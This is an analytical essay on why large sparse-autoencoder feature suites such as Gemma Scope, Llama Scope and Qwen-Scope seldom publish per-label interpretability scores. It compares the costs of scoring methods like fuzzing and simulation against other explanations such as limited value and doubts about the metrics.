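Someone who downloads a large set of labels usually can't tell which ones are wrong, because few releases give a score for each label. The two below that do so each cover fewer than half a million neurons. For suites with tens of millions of SAE features, researchers mostly report how accurately the SAEs rebuild the model's activations, and they tested labels on a sample or not at all. Cost helps explain why researchers moved away from simulation and why they score so few contexts. It explains the missing label scores less well, because an average score for every dictionary in a suite would cost a few thousand dollars.

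### What each release reports

*Llama Scope* (2024) is a suite of 256 SAEs covering every sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang et al., 2026) provides SAEs for seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026) introduces a separate suite, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, for the instruction-following versions of three Qwen3 models.

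Many suites include several versions of each SAE that differ only in how many features are active at once, so a suite's size depends on whether you count every version. Lieberum and colleagues count one version per site and width, which gives Gemma Scope 400 SAEs and 30 million features, though the full download has more than 2,000 SAEs. The table below applies the same rule to every suite. Llama Scope has about 21 million features, from four kinds of SAE in two widths at each of 32 layers. Qwen-Scope has about 26 million by this rule, and 37 million if you count every version.

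| Release | Size | Labels | Score | Scored on | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 neurons, OpenAI (2023) | 307,200 | All neurons | Simulation | All neurons | GPT-4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons, Choi and colleagues (2024) | 458,752 | All neurons, two labels each | Simulation | All neurons | Trained Llama 3.1 8B |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Over 30 million | None with the SAEs | Reconstruction; simulation and human ratings for a few SAEs | Number of features not stated | Unnamed model; people |
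| Labels for Gemma and Llama SAEs, Paulo and colleagues (2025) | Millions | Features that fire often enough | Fuzzing, detection, embedding | Samples of 500 or more | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B |
| Llama Scope (2024), on Neuronpedia | About 21 million | By GPT-4o mini | None on three feature pages | – | – |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | About 26 million | Used in one experiment | None for labels | – | – |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | About 9 million | None | Reconstruction | SAEs for two of the three models | None needed |

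Reconstruction scores measure the SAE and don't involve labels. One common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $x$ is the real activation, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's version of it and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A value of 0.2 means that the SAE leaves a fifth of the error that would remain if one always guessed the average. The other common measure is delta loss, which is how much worse the subject model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the real activations.

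Both measures are very cheap because one run covers every feature in the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. For a 131,072-feature SAE on Gemma 2 9B, that run would cost about 12 cents on an A100 rented at $1 per hour. Using Llama 70B to fuzz all the labels for the same dictionary would cost about $270 at late-2026 prices.

The label scores in the Gemma Scope paper come from an earlier study that compared three SAE designs. It used SAEs with 131,072 features at all three sites in layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. People rated how interpretable the features were, and a language model simulated activations from machine-written labels. The three designs did about equally well on both tests. Gemma Scope uses only one of them, so the study covered nine of the suite's combinations of site and layer and about 4 percent of its features.

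Paulo and colleagues worked with Neuronpedia to publish labels for three sets of Gemma 2 9B SAEs and two sets of Llama 3.1 8B SAEs. If the Gemma sets cover all 42 layers, they contain about 6.9 million features. The paper's scores come from samples, such as the 500 or more features they used to compare labelling methods. Their list of released data includes labels but not scores.

He and colleagues tested one feature from each of two models by steering, and found these features without using labels. They ran a refusal to help with hacking through the model, kept the features active on at least five tokens, and tried each one. Amplifying the chosen feature in Qwen3-4B raised refusals of unsafe prompts in one test set from 68.5 to 95 percent. It also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3.2 to 51.6 percent.

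Deng and colleagues did use labels in an experiment on safety training. A judge model picked out features whose labels seemed relevant to safety. Another model then wrote prompts based on those labels, and the researchers kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature. They found at least one such prompt for 99.74 percent of the target features.

That high figure is weak evidence that the labels are good, because each feature needs only one success. If only one in ten prompts written from a label activated its feature, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would still be 88 percent. The share of all generated prompts that activated their features would be a better measure of label quality.

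Anthropic's 2024 SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's 2024 SAEs for GPT-4 are not in the table because the models are closed. Outsiders can't record new activations from them to rescore the labels on fresh text. According to Paulo and colleagues, Anthropic's labelling method was similar to the one OpenAI had used for GPT-2.

### Does Neuronpedia score its labels?

Many people see SAE labels through Neuronpedia, which hosts Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B from the company Goodfire. Its search covers 50 million features and other vectors. An average score for the dictionary does little to help a visitor who finds a feature by searching for its label.

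Neuronpedia does not seem to score its bulk labels by default. Its page for one Llama Scope feature shows the label "phrases related to pricing, particularly costs per unit" with no score beside it. According to a note, GPT-4o mini wrote the label and a bot triggered the request. The labels for two other Llama Scope features, one about the word "description" and one about classifications of species and systems, have no scores beside them either. All three labels come from a method that Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* describes as a modified version of OpenAI's.

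Neuronpedia does support scoring. Its *eleuther_fuzz* page describes a fuzzing test that uses 100 activating contexts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones to calculate balanced accuracy. The page's list of recent scores has the label "Farming and agriculture" five times in a row, and another label five times before that. A bulk run over a dictionary would be more likely to produce a list of different labels, so people seem to score particular labels when they want to. Three feature pages and one list are thin evidence, though, and other releases on the site may differ.

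If all 50 million entries had labels, running this test on them with Llama 70B would cost about $203,000 at DeepInfra's prices, or $676,000 at the rates in Paulo and colleagues' paper.

Some features would also need more text. The pricing feature is active on about 0.001 percent of tokens, and its page uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3.1 million tokens in total. It would fire on about 31 of those tokens, too few for a test with 100 activating contexts. Paulo and colleagues had the same problem with the larger Gemma dictionaries. On average, 30 percent of features fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. The share fell to 15 percent when they used text closer to the SAEs' training data.

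Running another 10 million tokens through a 9-billion-parameter model costs only about 50 cents per dictionary, and the pricing feature would fire on about 100 of those tokens. A feature's rarity can therefore delay its score, but rarity doesn't explain why common features have no scores.

### The price of scoring 30 million features

The table below gives the cost of scoring a suite the size of Gemma Scope on 100 contexts per feature. The first price column uses the rates in Paulo and colleagues' paper, which are close to what a research group would have paid in 2024.

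| Method | Scorer | Paper's rates | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Embedding model | $15,600 | $2,400 |
| Detection | Llama 3.1 70B | $176,000 | $53,000 |
| Fuzzing | Llama 3.1 70B | $203,000 | $61,000 |
| Simulation, all at once | Llama 3.1 70B | $1.1 million | $315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | Llama 3.1 70B | $5.6 million | $1.9 million |
| Simulation, token by token | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then GPT-6 Luna | $66 million | $2.2 million |

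Paulo and colleagues put the extra cost of labels at $200 per million features, or $6,000 for the suite's 30 million. At the $790 per million estimated earlier from the full prompt, the total would be $24,000. Human labels would be far more expensive, since Choi and colleagues' expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron, and at that pace 30 million features would take 1.8 million hours.

For comparison, Lieberum and colleagues say that Gemma Scope used more than 20 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a fifth of the total is about 6.3 × 10²² operations. That would cost around $175,000 on A100s at $1 per hour each, running at about a third of their peak speed. Google used its own chips and also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations,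 so its actual costs were different.

Fuzzing every feature would therefore have cost about as much as the computation behind the whole suite. All-at-once simulation would have cost six times as much, and token-by-token simulation on Claude about 375 times as much. A team that had just paid for the SAEs would understandably not want to pay again to score every label.

Scoring only a sample of features would have cost far less. Labelling and fuzzing 1,000 features from one dictionary costs about $7.55 at the paper's rates and gives the average score to within half a percentage point. Doing this for 400 dictionaries would cost around $3,000, less than 2 percent of the estimated computing cost. For all 2,000 SAEs in the full download, it would cost about $15,000, compared with roughly $1 million for fuzzing every feature.

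### Where authors give cost as a reason

The clearest statements about cost concern simulation. Paulo and colleagues say that researchers normally simulate only a few examples per feature "due to its high cost", and that cost also affects which examples they choose. Researchers usually combine the strongest activations with random text because this gives steadier scores from a small sample, even though it underrepresents typical activations.

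EleutherAI used detection and fuzzing for most of its experiments in 2024 and called them "inexpensive and scalable". It also objected to simulation because a label can be much too broad and still score well, so the team might have preferred other tests even if simulation had been free.

Choi and colleagues also cite cost several times, first as a reason for training a small simulator. In one comparison of prompt formats, they scored labels for 2,000 neurons with the trained simulator but only 100 with the prompted one, again because of cost.

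They also give cost as the reason for not scoring the final labels on a second set of contexts. They had used the first set to choose the best of 25 labels, so those scores could be slightly too high. The second test would have taken 116 GPU hours, or about $208 at the price they paid for the main run. That would have added 1 percent to the roughly $21,100 already spent on writing and scoring the labels. On the 64 GPUs they had used for scoring, the test would have taken less than two hours.

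The extra test probably wasn't worth running, even though the project could likely have afforded the $208. Choi and colleagues checked 100 neurons on both sets and found that the scores were highly correlated and differed by only 0.04 on average. They also say they cared more about comparisons than absolute scores. When researchers cite cost, they may mean that the result would add too little to justify even a small expense.

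The oldest release in the table doesn't fit the cost explanation well. OpenAI called its method "quite compute intensive" but still used GPT-4 to simulate every neuron it had labelled. OpenAI owned GPT-4 and had only about 1 percent as many neurons to score as Gemma Scope has features. At the paper's rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all-at-once simulation on 100 contexts would cost $97,000 for 307,200 neurons and $9.5 million for 30 million features.

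The link to cost is even weaker for the large suites. He et al. list automated labelling as future work. They mention as a separate limitation that training and evaluating SAEs "remains computationally expensive", but don't connect the two. Lieberum et al. discuss the cost of training and storage in detail, but don't give cost as a reason for the limited label scores.

### Cheaper scoring did not bring more scores

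By late 2026, fuzzing on Llama 70B cost about 70 percent less than at the paper's rates, but neither Qwen suite came with scored labels. If price had been the main obstacle, later releases should report more label scores than earlier ones.

Labelling and scoring a sample of 1,000 features from one dictionary costs about $2.25 at late-2026 prices. Under the counting rule in the table of releases, Qwen3-Instruct SAE has about 285 dictionaries and Qwen-Scope has 360. An average fuzzing score for every dictionary would therefore cost about $640 for the first suite and $810 for the second. He and colleagues trained the Qwen3-Instruct SAE dictionaries on 14 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, so they could probably have afforded the $640.

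Ready-made tests were also available. He and colleagues cite several standard evaluation protocols, including SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark for comparing SAEs, but they reported reconstruction and the steering experiment instead. These are only two suites, and the prices leave out the staff time needed to set up a labelling pipeline. Still, a bill of a few hundred dollars is unlikely to have determined which scores were reported.

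Only the two smallest releases in the table have a score for every label. They are also the only ones in which a single team made labels its main product and scored all of them. The makers of the large suites released SAEs, which other researchers can use without labels. Because the smallest releases also had a different purpose, the table can't show whether size or purpose mattered more.

Paulo and colleagues published labels for millions of features but scores only for samples, as one would expect if the size of a release affected how much of it was scored. At their rates, scoring 6.9 million Gemma labels by fuzzing would have cost about $47,000, more than twice what Choi and colleagues spent in total.

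Choi and colleagues also had a practical reason to score everything. Their method uses scores to choose among 25 candidate labels, so it can't produce a final label without them. Paulo and colleagues write one label per feature, so they can publish it without scoring it. EleutherAI did score every feature in one small case in 2024, a circuit that a model used to guess people's professions from their biographies. The team wanted to understand those particular features, so a sample would not have been enough.

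### Averages, outside labels and doubts about the scores

Many researchers needed only average scores. The earlier study behind Gemma Scope's label scores tested whether one SAE design was more interpretable than another, and Paulo and colleagues say that combined scores can reveal a poor SAE. This explains why researchers score samples, but not why the Qwen suites don't include scores for even a sample.

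The makers of SAEs may also expect someone else to write the labels. Lieberum and colleagues thank Neuronpedia for building an interactive demo, and Paulo and colleagues later published labels for some of the same SAEs. Neuronpedia also displays labels for Llama Scope. This divides the work but leaves no one clearly responsible for checking the labels. The SAE makers evaluate reconstruction and the labellers test a sample, so the website can display a label that neither team has scored.

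Unscored labels can be poor, as Meng and colleagues found when they checked Neuronpedia's labels for a Gemma 3 27B dictionary by hand. That dictionary may be unusual, but visitors to the site can't easily tell whether another dictionary's labels are better.

Some uses of features don't require labels. Deng and colleagues argue that "interpretability should move beyond description", and most of their experiments select features by comparing activations. For example, researchers can find a feature for Chinese text by looking for features that are much more active on Chinese than on other languages, then test whether suppressing the feature stops the model from switching into Chinese. A label score would add little to that experiment, and the limited value of label scores seems to explain what Qwen-Scope reports better than cost does.

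Some authors may also distrust the scores. Lieberum and colleagues say there is "no consensus" on a reliable measure of the quality of an SAE or its features, and they list a good automatic measure of interpretability as an open problem. But this doubt applies equally to reconstruction scores, which they published for every SAE, so doubt alone can't explain why they published label scores for only a few. Cost probably mattered too, since reconstruction scores cost a few cents per SAE.

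Paulo and Belrose (2026) object more specifically in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that a label score depends on both the feature and the label, so a low score may mean that the feature has no clear pattern or that the explainer missed it. For example, a wider label was enough to raise the buffer feature's detection score. Someone judging the SAE might reasonably avoid label scores, but checking whether a label is right still requires them.

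*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and ranks the kinds of evidence for a feature's description. It rates the evidence as weak if the label rests only on selected activating examples, and moderate if the label also predicts activity on new positive and negative examples, as in detection. Strong evidence requires difficult negatives and proof that the label separates the feature from similar ones. By this standard, even fuzzing every label in Gemma Scope would give only moderate evidence, because the negatives are random.

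These two papers appeared in 2026, so they can't have influenced the releases of 2023 and 2024. They show that the doubts have continued while prices have fallen, and a team planning a suite now could cite them as a reason to leave out label scores.

Cost is a more convincing explanation for Neuronpedia than for the makers of the suites. Its visitors use individual labels, so scoring a sample of 1,000 can't replace scoring them all. The site depends partly on grants, and $203,000 would be a large expense for a test that gives only moderate evidence about each label. This is an inference from the price and how people use the site.
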